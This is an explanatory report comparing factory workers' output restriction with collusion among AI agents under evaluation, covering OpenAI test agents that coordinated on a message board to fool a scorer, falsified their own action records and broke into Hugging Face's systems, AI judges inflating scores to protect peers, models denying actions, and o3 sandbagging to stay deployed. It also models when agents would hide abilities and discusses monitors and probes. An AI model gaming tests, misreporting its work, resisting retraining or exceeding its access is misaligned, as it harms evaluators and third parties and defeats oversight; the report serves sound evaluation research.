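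These results come from games, including one about bluffing, so a model might reasonably treat a secret tool as part of the game. Accepting a neutrally worded offer is also weaker evidence of willingness to cheat than accepting one described as unfair. Still, Qwen and Claude accepted harmless tools much less often under the same neutral wording, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

The researchers also asked the newer models whether they had accepted the tool. Three of the four sometimes denied it, almost always when told that the observer could see only their public report and not the record of their decision. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting a secret tool in every such case, though it often denied accepting fair tools too. An evaluator relying on these agents' own accounts would have missed much of the collusion.

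### AI judges that favour other AIs

Companies increasingly use AI models to grade or monitor other models. An AI judge might go easy on the agents it checks, like the inspector who went along with the wiremen at Hawthorne. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another AI agent, for instance by inflating its score. They called this peer preservation.

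*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of that work with five models. In one scenario, a model had to score another agent's answers, which deserved to fail, knowing that a low score would lead to the agent's removal. The models tended to favour the other agent, and usually did so more when records described it as a good collaborator. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size, since results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

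The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI. This suggests that they weren't acting out of loyalty to other AIs, though it does not explain why they misreported the scores. They would still be unreliable judges if they spared anyone whose job was at stake.

A judge can also favour similar models without trying to protect them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They compared the judges' marks with how similar each model was to its judge, using a measure of the form

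similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get 90 percent of questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would match on 82 percent. If they instead match on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

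All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. This can happen without favouritism. If a judge and a model both wrongly believe that the answer is C, the judge will mark C as correct.

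A judge that shares a model's mistakes gains nothing from passing them, unlike the service staff in Roy's shop, who got favours in return for their help. Penalising leniency would therefore not help the judge detect them. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, so it cannot show how large the problem is for current judges.

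## OpenAI's test agents and their shared message board, July 2026

In most of the collusion experiments, researchers gave the agents a channel to talk on, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made their own. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board to work together on ways to fool the scorer, the automatic part of the test that decides whether an agent has passed. About 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the closest real case so far of AI agents colluding against an evaluator.

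The agents wanted to score higher than they deserved, so this was not output restriction. But like workers who restrict output, they had to agree on a plan and get individuals to make sacrifices for the rest, and any one of them could have exposed the others.

METR and OpenAI each published an account on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a longer technical report.

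### From one request for help to 70,000 messages

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. Some had budgets large enough to run for days.

The agents passed messages through an internal service for installing software. They also used security flaws and leaked credentials to reach the internet and other companies' systems. The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages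 and files.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. The next day, hundreds of agents left what they were doing to join the attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to some of the company's systems and copied private data before it shut them out on 13 July. METR counted 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them took part. Most of the 533 had found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never posted there.

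### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any of its models. These tasks made up 93 percent of those that the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs, or at least 269 tasks, cannot be broken into through the named flaw. Either the estimate is too high, or models had given correct answers to 70 or more of these tasks, presumably by some other method.

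An agent with a hard task turned to the board only if it kept working on the task, and OpenAI found that agents took part more often when it allowed them more reasoning. An operator in Roy's shop could respond to a badly set rate by slowing down and taking the guaranteed pay, but the test gave the agents nothing for stopping.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, even impossible ones. They could have submitted it and passed, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The published paper on the test describes a second check, on whether the agent used the named flaw, but OpenAI's version did not include it. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the evidence in their transcripts would disqualify them. Some warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

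Much of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to get past this imaginary check. The agents hoped that records stored at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. No agent could learn this from experience, because submitting an answer ended its run. The wiremen at Hawthorne also acted on a fear that nobody in the room had seen come true, but they would have been there to see what happened if somebody had exceeded the limit.

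OpenAI says none of this work improved the agents' scores. Many of the agents may never have had the chance to submit an answer, because a large share of those on the board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The second agent decided to delegate and became the main coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on, and 9 of 30 randomly picked agents had received a job from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

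Most of its assignments were meant to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of what agents had done, or interfere with the scoring.

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could claim ownership of a job, call a "hold" to make others wait, or veto a plan. In one team, a file that everybody depended on disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked it.

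The rules often worked less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that a third was clogging a shared system and had ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents did this, though one apparently acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

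METR thinks the group reached some results that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone. It cannot say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. In the days it studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Recruiting agents to risk their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could make the agent that ran them fail its task. For instance, an agent might shut down its own target program to see whether an easier one would replace it. If none did, the agent could no longer pass. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run such experiments.

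Suppose an experiment costs the volunteer its whole chance of passing, q, and raises the chance of each of N other agents by b. The group as a whole can expect more passes if

Nb > q

With 500 other agents each gaining a tenth of a percentage point, Nb is 0.5. The experiment is then worthwhile for the group if the volunteer's chance of passing, q, is below 0.5, although the volunteer gains nothing. Recruiters therefore did best to look for agents with a low q. Poisoned agents seemed ideal because they expected to fail anyway.

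One poisoned agent promised to take part in the experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score to lose and that the result would save "hundreds". The message also seems to have asked it to submit a wrong answer on purpose. The agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. METR did not confirm that it followed through. An agent with a very large budget left gave in to similar pressure and concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

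These agents miscalculated. A poisoned agent had seen the correct flag and could have passed by submitting it, because nothing checked how it got the flag, so its real q was close to 1. The agents it hoped to save could have passed the same way, without any sacrifice.

At least one agent backed out. It had come up with the idea of rigging an agent's workspace to send back information about the scorer after the agent had finished. As its own run was ending, it put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20 percent and thought the plan would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases. It removed what it had set up minutes before submitting its answer.

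METR did not notice agents trying to free-ride on others' work. In the envelope experiment, by contrast, people who were judged as a group and did not talk to each other mostly left it to others to hold back.

### Why agents joined the attack

METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and mark every reason each agent gave for joining.

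| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

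The model also labelled learning about the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail.

Most agents therefore seem to have joined because they thought the attack might help with their own tasks. METR also emphasises a general inclination to help peers, though only about a fifth of these agents mentioned it. The risky experiments are better evidence for that inclination, because the agents that volunteered for them expected no benefit.

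Agents often recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that declined to take part because the activity was malicious. Another kept using its stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI says "some agents" withdrew and quotes two refusals, so probably more than one agent withdrew, but neither account gives a total.

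In one case the group held back on ethical grounds. An agent that had gained access to an email account suggested asking the owner of a private dataset for permission to use it, and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The name on the veto matches that of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out the first successful attack, so it evidently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

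### Nobody told a human

METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what the other agents were doing. It found between 3 and 6, but none of them did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anybody, but did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. For example, one agent that found an exposed private key called on the other agents to contain the problem.

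The men at Hawthorne had a rule against informing and punished those who broke it. Neither investigation describes such a rule among the agents, or threats against an agent that might inform. As far as their written reasoning shows, most of the agents never considered informing.

METR found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to escape human notice. However, their efforts to deceive the scorer also damaged the records that people would later rely on. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out others that were harder to spot.

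OpenAI's staff missed several warnings. Agents had been using earlier message boards since May, and a team at the company saw one agent doing so that month. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using such a board, but advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic caused an outage, and engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of the response did not understand what the board was or why it mattered. Agents had a new board running less than three days after the rebuild. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

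### A research model without the usual safeguards

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and part of that training took place while the earlier boards existed.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It also did not run the monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers. These are the company's own early results. They suggest that agents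 in ordinary use would behave much better, but they do not show what happens once such agents find a message board full of agents already cheating.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Sydney Von Arx and colleagues had found more than 15,000 edits to a German programmers' wiki by a separate group of OpenAI agents, which had used it as a message board.

OpenAI limited the outside investigators to studying the period from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove anything that was not public. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. But OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training that would help explain the model's behaviour.

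The researchers left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved.

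METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from the board itself. The findings about the agents' motives, and the count of agents that thought of telling a human, depend much more on the model's judgement. Any bias in that judgement would probably make the agents look better than they were.

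### Did training teach the agents to defer to each other?

OpenAI trains its models to divide large jobs among subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes that this habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. In training, an agent would leave a note somewhere shared, often as a reminder to itself, and other agents found the note and realised they could collaborate there. When OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

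This may explain why the agents talked to each other, but not why they did what others told them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay by Anderson that draws on an earlier conference talk, attributes to OpenAI the stronger view that training as subagents was an important reason the agents deferred to one another. OpenAI's August accounts treat the agents' habit of adopting each other's goals as a separate problem and do not trace it to a particular kind of training.

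Some of the agents' reasoning does look like deference. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent, with no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A volunteer for one of the risky experiments wrote, "We should obey collective." A subagent that has learned to carry out orders might well react like this to a message from an agent it does not know.

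But much of the cooperation needs no such explanation. Nearly all the agents were trying to get past the same scorer, so a coordinator's plan usually helped them too. Only a quarter of the 100 joiners gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason, and agents ignored holds when it suited them. Most were also copies of one model, so they could have reached the same conclusion independently, much as Lee's Claude sellers all opened at exactly 2.50.

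Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. Training may have encouraged that inclination directly, since OpenAI found cases in which the research model had been rewarded for cheating and for probing systems it was not supposed to touch.

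The behaviour may have come from subagent training, or the models may have learned to collude because it generally pays. Anderson would find the first explanation less worrying. The rise in serious communication during training is consistent with both. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they had trained as subagents would help show which is right, but neither OpenAI nor METR reports such a test.

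Deference is the more convincing explanation for why one agent dropped its objection when another wrote "GO", and for some of the cases in which agents gave up their own tasks. But a shared goal of beating the scorer may be enough to explain why hundreds of agents joined the attack.

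## Where the factory cases and the AI cases match and differ

The agents on OpenAI's message board tried to get passes they had not earned, whereas factory workers mostly hid how much they could do. The closest factory parallel is therefore the cheating workers did because rates were badly set. Operators in Roy's shop who could not make the quota by following the rules got help to speed up their machines or alter their job records. Agents with seemingly impossible tasks likewise tried to swap in easier ones and falsify the record of their actions.

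Impossible tasks drove agents to cheat, as METR concluded, but an agent with an easy task could submit its answer and stop. It had no reason to cap its output, because it had no reason to fear that passing would make the next task harder. Some of the factory operators' rule-breaking produced real parts, while a forged pass is useless. The factory record therefore supports expecting groups to cheat when a target is out of reach.

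### No evidence yet of joint sandbagging

Joint sandbagging, in which several AI agents deliberately underperform together on a test of their abilities, needs evidence of its own. No known experiment or incident report describes agents agreeing to do this, either openly or tacitly.

In the closest group experiment, Nakamura and colleagues measured whether pairs of agents served themselves at their team's expense. But the team's task was not an ability test, and a private channel changed what the pairs wrote more clearly than what they did.

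The sandbagging test in *Propensities Please* is closer to a rate cut, although it tests one model at a time. A note before each harmless question presents it as part of the "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery", an invented test of dangerous capabilities. The note warns that any version of the model scoring above a ceiling will have its capability for sabotage removed. The researchers also train the model on made-up documents that support this story. They count a wrong answer as sandbagging only if another AI model judges from the transcript that the mistake was deliberate. This rule would miss a model like Cedar, which underperformed without leaving any sign in its answers.

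The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a test can show that an agent has an ability, but can't rule one out if the agent has a reason to hide it. A group that sandbagged well would look like a group of weak models. Researchers also don't seem to have tried the most direct experiment, which would put several agents under a shared ceiling like the one in the envelope study.

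### Why an agent might hold back for a later test

A pieceworker who holds back gives up some pay now to protect the future piece rate. Holding back is worthwhile when g < k + δpL/(1 − δ). Most of these terms look different for an AI agent taking a single test.

| Term | Pieceworker | AI agent taking one test |
|---|---|---|
| g, the gain from showing full ability | Extra pay for the day | A pass, if training has taught the agent to seek one |
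| p, the chance of a bad consequence | The chance of a rate cut | The chance that the developer retrains or restricts the model |
| L, the later loss | Lower pay on every day that follows | Falls on later runs of the model |
| δ, the weight on the next period | High for anyone who expects to stay | Near zero, because the run ends |
| k, the group's penalty | Ridicule, blows, refusal to help | Little more than disapproval |

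If δ and k are both zero, the condition becomes g < 0. An agent that gains anything from a high score should then show everything it can do, like the worker who is leaving on Friday.

At least one model, however, has acted on a motive that extended beyond the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites tests by Apollo, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on science questions to remain in deployment. This is evidence about a single model, but it means an evaluator cannot assume that δ is zero.

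Memory could help restore the motive. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that use their own Google and GitHub accounts to leave lessons, handover notes and poems for future versions of themselves. Some agents have already passed information between tests. According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. After 13 July, another group of OpenAI agents rediscovered the message board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages.

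An agent could learn from notes like these that high scores had led to retraining, much as newcomers learned about rate cuts from older workers. But knowing what will happen to later runs does not give the agent in the present run a reason to care about them.

Training could give AI agents a reason to hold back. If a developer trained them on a series of tasks in which a good result made the next task harder, holding back early would earn more reward over the whole series. The agents would learn to do so for the same reason as the agent in the bandit problem that Dyer and colleagues analysed. Selection could have a similar effect without any reward. If a developer retrains every version that scores too high on a dangerous-capability test and releases the others, the released versions will include any that underperform on the test.

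An agent might also care about other copies. Suppose retraining would affect m later copies, each of which would lose L. Let α be the weight the agent gives to another copy's loss, where 0 means that it does not care and 1 means that it cares as much as about its own. With δ and k at zero, it holds back if

g < αmpL

For example, suppose a high score earns the agent one pass but has a 50 percent chance of leading to retraining, which would take the equivalent of a tenth of a pass from each of 1,000 later copies. The copies' expected loss totals 50 passes, so the agent should hold back if α is above 0.02. With so many copies, even very slight concern for them could be enough to make the agent hold back, whereas a fast worker on the $8 job had only nine workmates to consider.

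The July agents' self-sacrifice suggests that α can be above zero. Some set up trip-wires, scripts that would send information about the scorer to the board after the agent submitted its answers. An agent's run ended when it submitted, so it couldn't use the information from its own trip-wire, and a faulty trip-wire could make the agent fail. Another agent tried to force its own workspace to restart so that the others could learn how to do it. Its transcript ends there, and the others warned each other not to repeat the experiment.

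However, most of the volunteers thought they were giving up very little. An agent risking its own chance of passing, q, to raise the chance of each of N others by b should volunteer if αNb > q. A "poisoned" agent thought its q was close to zero, so even slight concern for the others (a small α) was enough for it to volunteer. The agent that removed its trip-wire just before submitting had more to lose and chose its own task. Some volunteers also wrote that they should obey the group, which is deference rather than concern. The volunteers were helping agents that were running at the same time on the same board, which is very different from failing a test today to spare a copy that will run next year.

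### Copies that meet without arranging it

Factory workers had to learn their output ceiling from each other. Copies of one model may not need to, as *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) showed with a quiz modelled on the incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

Between 2 and 128 copies of a model took the same four-question quiz. Each copy had private notes with the answers to two of the questions. The answers were random numbers, so the copies could not have learned them in training. All the copies could edit a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find an answer only by guessing the exact title of the page where another copy had posted it. The instructions forbade sharing answers and did not mention that the other participants were copies. The researchers measured collusion as the share of answers missing from a copy's notes that it got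 right after reading another copy's page.

| Copies taking the quiz | Average of five models | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 21% | 34% |
| 16 | 39% | 62% | 73% |
| 128 | 56% | 87% | 93% |

The copies met because they tended to choose the same titles. Two Gemma copies picked the same title 64 percent of the time, and two Qwen copies did so 30 percent of the time.

The rise with group size is mostly arithmetic. If π is the chance that one copy with the answer has posted it under the title another copy looks up, and h copies have the answer, the chance of finding it is

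1 − (1 − π)^h

If π is 5 percent, this probability is 5 percent with one such copy, 34 percent with eight and 96 percent with 64. Predictions of this kind, based only on how pairs behaved, differed from the measured rate by a median of about two percentage points in groups of up to 16.

In larger groups most models colluded more than predicted, partly because copies responded to what others had already written. When Tan and colleagues showed pairs of Gemma copies a page from a 64-copy game, the share of copies that posted an answer they had only just become able to give rose from 20 to 63 percent. In a further test, answers to a question nobody had asked raised posting more than answers the copies needed, so the copies were not returning a favour, as an operator and a crib attendant might. They seem to have picked up posting as a custom, as a newcomer to a workshop does. Not every model responded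 this way, and answers to the first question made Qwen copies post less.

Something similar happened on OpenAI's message board. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, and nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Other agents then copied the second agent's mailbox.

Copies of different models are less likely to make the same choice by chance. A Qwen copy and a Gemma copy chose the same title only 5 percent of the time, and all eleven mixtures of the two models colluded less than the weighted average of groups made up of only one model. Models also differed widely. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the instructions forbade it, but colluded in 55 percent of cases without that rule. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever colluded either way. The largest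 groups included only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so nobody knows how stronger models would behave in groups of that size.

These copies colluded to raise their scores. Copies could also sandbag together without finding each other, if they all made the same choice. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 copies of a model and uses the best result, and each copy has a 95 percent chance of holding back. If the copies decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. At least one will almost certainly show what the others can do, as a single fast worker did at Midvale. If they all reason alike and make the same choice, the chance is 95 percent. Real copies fall somewhere between these cases, since Lee's Claude sellers all opened at the same price but Anthropic's game-building agents often chose different names.

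Copies of an AI model can therefore coordinate through their similarity, without the talk and apprenticeship that workers needed, at least on simple choices. Similarity is less likely to be enough for a plan with several steps, such as missing the hard questions while answering the easy ones convincingly, because the copies would have to agree on every step.

### Persuasion instead of punishment

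The wiremen at Hawthorne punished a rate buster with ridicule and blows. The agents on the message board argued with each other. In one case, other agents told one that had plenty of budget left to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". Agents also obeyed orders and vetoes from agents that had no authority over them.

Punishment works best when its target will still be around afterward, and a wireman at Hawthorne had to face the same thirteen men every day. On the board, agents could do nothing to another agent once it had submitted its answer. They also had trouble knowing whom to punish, since anyone could post under any name and only 429 of some 63,000 messages carried a signature. Anthropic notes that agents currently struggle when they have to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers.

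Agents can still try to coerce each other. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put agents in a shared codebase and told them to convert it into different programming languages. They tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. The agents on OpenAI's board probably had less reason to fight because nearly all of them were trying to beat the same scorer.

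A plan to sandbag would be harder for a group to keep to. If training had taught the agents to seek high scores, each would gain by breaking the agreement, and they could not easily see from separate workspaces who had broken it. When the envelope stuffers were in a similar position and could not talk, they worked at almost full speed. Agents that relied on persuasion probably could not keep such an agreement for long unless they were already inclined to make the same choice, in which case that inclination would be a greater worry than anything they said to each other.

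### Favours and shared mistakes

Companies have begun to use one AI agent to manage and assess another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) warns that the managing agent may misjudge the other if a poor review would lead to its shutdown. Inspectors and time-checkers in Roy's shop went easy on operators partly because the operators did them favours. Some AI judges also seem to respond to a good working relationship.

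*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the original study by Potter and colleagues, found that models would protect another model even by disabling a shutdown process or copying its weights elsewhere. Judges in the replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, were usually more protective of an agent with a good record of cooperation.

The judge's leniency resembles an inspector returning a favour, except that the judge had nothing to gain from the agent afterwards. The judge was often knowingly lenient. When one model, Kimi K2.5, broke its instructions to protect another agent, its reasoning nearly always noted the conflict and gave a justification.

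A judge can also be lenient because it shares a model's mistakes, which is different from loyalty to its own kind. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models as monitors and found that they often rated an action more favourably when it appeared in the conversation as their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just produced and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or by people. Tan and colleagues found no general tendency for copies to respond more strongly to notes their own model had written.

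An inspector grew more lenient as he got to know the operators, so a new inspector might be strict for a while. A monitor that has no memory of earlier cases can't grow lenient in this way. But if it makes the same mistakes as the agents, it will miss the same things from its first day onward.

### Do AI agents have anything to protect?

The most serious objection to the comparison is that workers had real interests and grievances. They had rent to pay, they got tired, and they could lose their jobs. Pendleton and colleagues emphasise that the sociologists explained restriction by the unequal relationship between workers and managers, and that Lupton doubted whether the two sides could ever have the same interests. In one of the factories that William Brown studied, a foreman challenged a custom that let semi-skilled workers control the speed of their machines, and the whole factory immediately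 went on strike. A formula about future earnings alone can hardly explain that strike. An AI agent has no rent to pay, and its conduct is a product of training. On this view, somebody who wants to know whether agents will hold back should study how developers train them, not how factory workers behaved.

AI agents can express grievances, but that does little to answer the objection, because an agent can repeat a worker's complaint without having the worker's interests. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment in which agents given grinding, repetitive work became more likely to doubt the legitimacy of the system they worked in. When asked to write instructions for future agents, they passed these attitudes on. The researchers had not prompted them with any ideology. They suggest that agents learn such views from human writing, which is full of complaints about work, and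 they do not claim that the agents are conscious.

The argument from incentives does not depend on grievances. It requires only that behaviour responds to its consequences. The workers Lupton studied kept using methods that gave good results, and did not need to know why those methods worked. Training an AI agent similarly makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent in the bandit problem is a mathematical construct with no feelings about its evaluator, yet it holds back when doing so increases its total reward.

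This reply fails when the consequences do not affect whatever is adapting. A man who worked too fast was paid the lower rate himself and could act differently on the next job. When a model scores high on a dangerous-capability test, the developer may retrain it, but the run that produced the score is over. Consequences do shape the model during training, but training usually rewards high scores. A model that holds back on a real test must therefore have reasoned about what would follow or carried over a habit from elsewhere. We cannot learn from the factory studies how likely either is.

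The reply also does little to predict what a particular model will do. Workers' interests were similar enough that Mathewson found restriction in 105 establishments. AI models differ much more under the same incentives. When Tan and colleagues removed the rule against sharing answers, collusion rose in eight of fourteen models, stayed about the same in four and fell in two. With 128 copies and the rule in force, Qwen3-8B colluded in 87 percent of cases and Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, in 13 percent. Both had the same reason to cheat on the quiz, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The researchers do not know the cause but suggest it may be training, as the objection would predict.

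Habits can also outlast the incentives that produced them. Burawoy's operators kept to an output ceiling after much of the threat behind it had gone, and OpenAI's agents may have kept a habit of leaving notes that they learned in training. An evaluator who considered only what agents could gain from a particular test could therefore miss collusion they had learned elsewhere.

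## What the factory evidence suggests for evaluating groups of AI agents

Employers who reduced output restriction changed what workers stood to lose by working fast, how management measured the work, or who did the checking. People who evaluate groups of AI agents can try the same changes. Some are easier with agents, because an evaluator can train a copy of an agent or read its internal computations. It is probably harder to make a promise that an agent has reason to believe.

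### Promising not to cut the rate

Lincoln Electric lowers a piece rate only when the method changes, and the Lancashire price lists held employers to their rates for decades. A developer could similarly promise not to restrict or retrain a model for scoring high on a test. This would remove the motive that OpenAI's o3 seems to have acted on when it did badly on science questions so that it would stay deployed.

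No responsible developer can make this promise in full. As Taylor and colleagues point out, companies widely use tests of dangerous abilities to decide when to apply extra safeguards. A company that promised to ignore the results would have little reason to run the tests.

A developer could still promise a milder response, such as limiting who may use a dangerous model while leaving the model itself unchanged. That would reduce L, the loss that follows a high score, but only if retraining would set back the model's goals more than restricted use would. The prompts in *Propensities Please* gave the model the goal of helping as many users as possible, which both retraining and restricted use would hinder.

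The model would also have to believe the promise. Workers at Lincoln knew that the company had mostly kept its word for decades, while a model has only its training and what the evaluator tells it. Evaluators often tell models things that are untrue, as with the invented test in *Propensities Please*. A model that has learned about such experiments has good reason to doubt a promise that its score will have no consequences. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a promise reduces sandbagging.

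Taylor and colleagues warn that a developer who uses a shallow retraining method to remove a dangerous skill may only teach the model not to show it. The model would then underperform on the next test without having planned to.

### Measuring ability without the agent's cooperation

A developer that has to respond to dangerous abilities can at least make hiding them less useful. Suppose evaluators will discover a hidden ability anyway with probability e. Hiding it then lowers the chance of retraining by only p(1 − e), and an agent that cares about later copies holds back if

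g < αmp(1 − e)L

In the earlier example with 1,000 later copies, the agent held back if α, the weight it gave to another copy's loss, was above 0.02. If evaluators find nine out of ten hidden abilities, the agent holds back only if α is above 0.2.

An evaluator can train a model on the tested task to bring out ability it may be hiding, whereas rate setters had to time a worker who might have been dawdling. In the auditing game, the rules allowed the blue team up to sixteen worked examples, about as many as people might write by hand for a real test. Training on a single correct one brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model.

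This is especially useful against a group of copies, because the evaluator can train one copy separately without the others finding out or putting pressure on it. If they all run on the same model, that copy's abilities are good evidence of what the others can do. A rate setter who took one machinist aside learned only about that machinist, who then had to go back to his workmates.

But testing a single copy may not show what a group like the July agents can do together. To measure joint ability, an evaluator would have to train and test a whole team, and nobody has shown that one example is enough for that.

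Evaluators can also look for signs of collusion inside the models. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), from Oxford's Witt Lab, used probes like those that gave high readings on Cedar to score each agent for deception, then combined the scores to judge the group. On scenarios like those used in training, the probes separated colluding groups from honest ones perfectly. On other kinds of scenario, including a blackjack game with coded messages, a colluding group scored higher than an honest one 60 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

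Even a fairly good probe would raise many false alarms if collusion were rare. Suppose 10 groups out of 1,000 collude, and a probe flags 8 of them along with a tenth of the honest groups. Of the 107 flagged groups, 99 are innocent. Such a probe can help the evaluator decide which transcripts to read, but it cannot establish whether a group colluded.

### Tasks that agents can finish

Operators in Roy's shop had the most to gain from breaking the rules on jobs where they could not earn the bonus by following them. The July agents used their message board almost entirely to discuss tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. A task that somebody has already completed by permitted means is the test designer's equivalent of a well-set rate.

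Checking every task this way takes a lot of work, because somebody has to solve it first. It can also remove the most useful part of a test. Evaluators most want to know whether a new model can do what earlier ones could not, and some tasks that nobody has solved are hard but solvable. In July, deleting every unsolved task would have removed 22 percent of the test.

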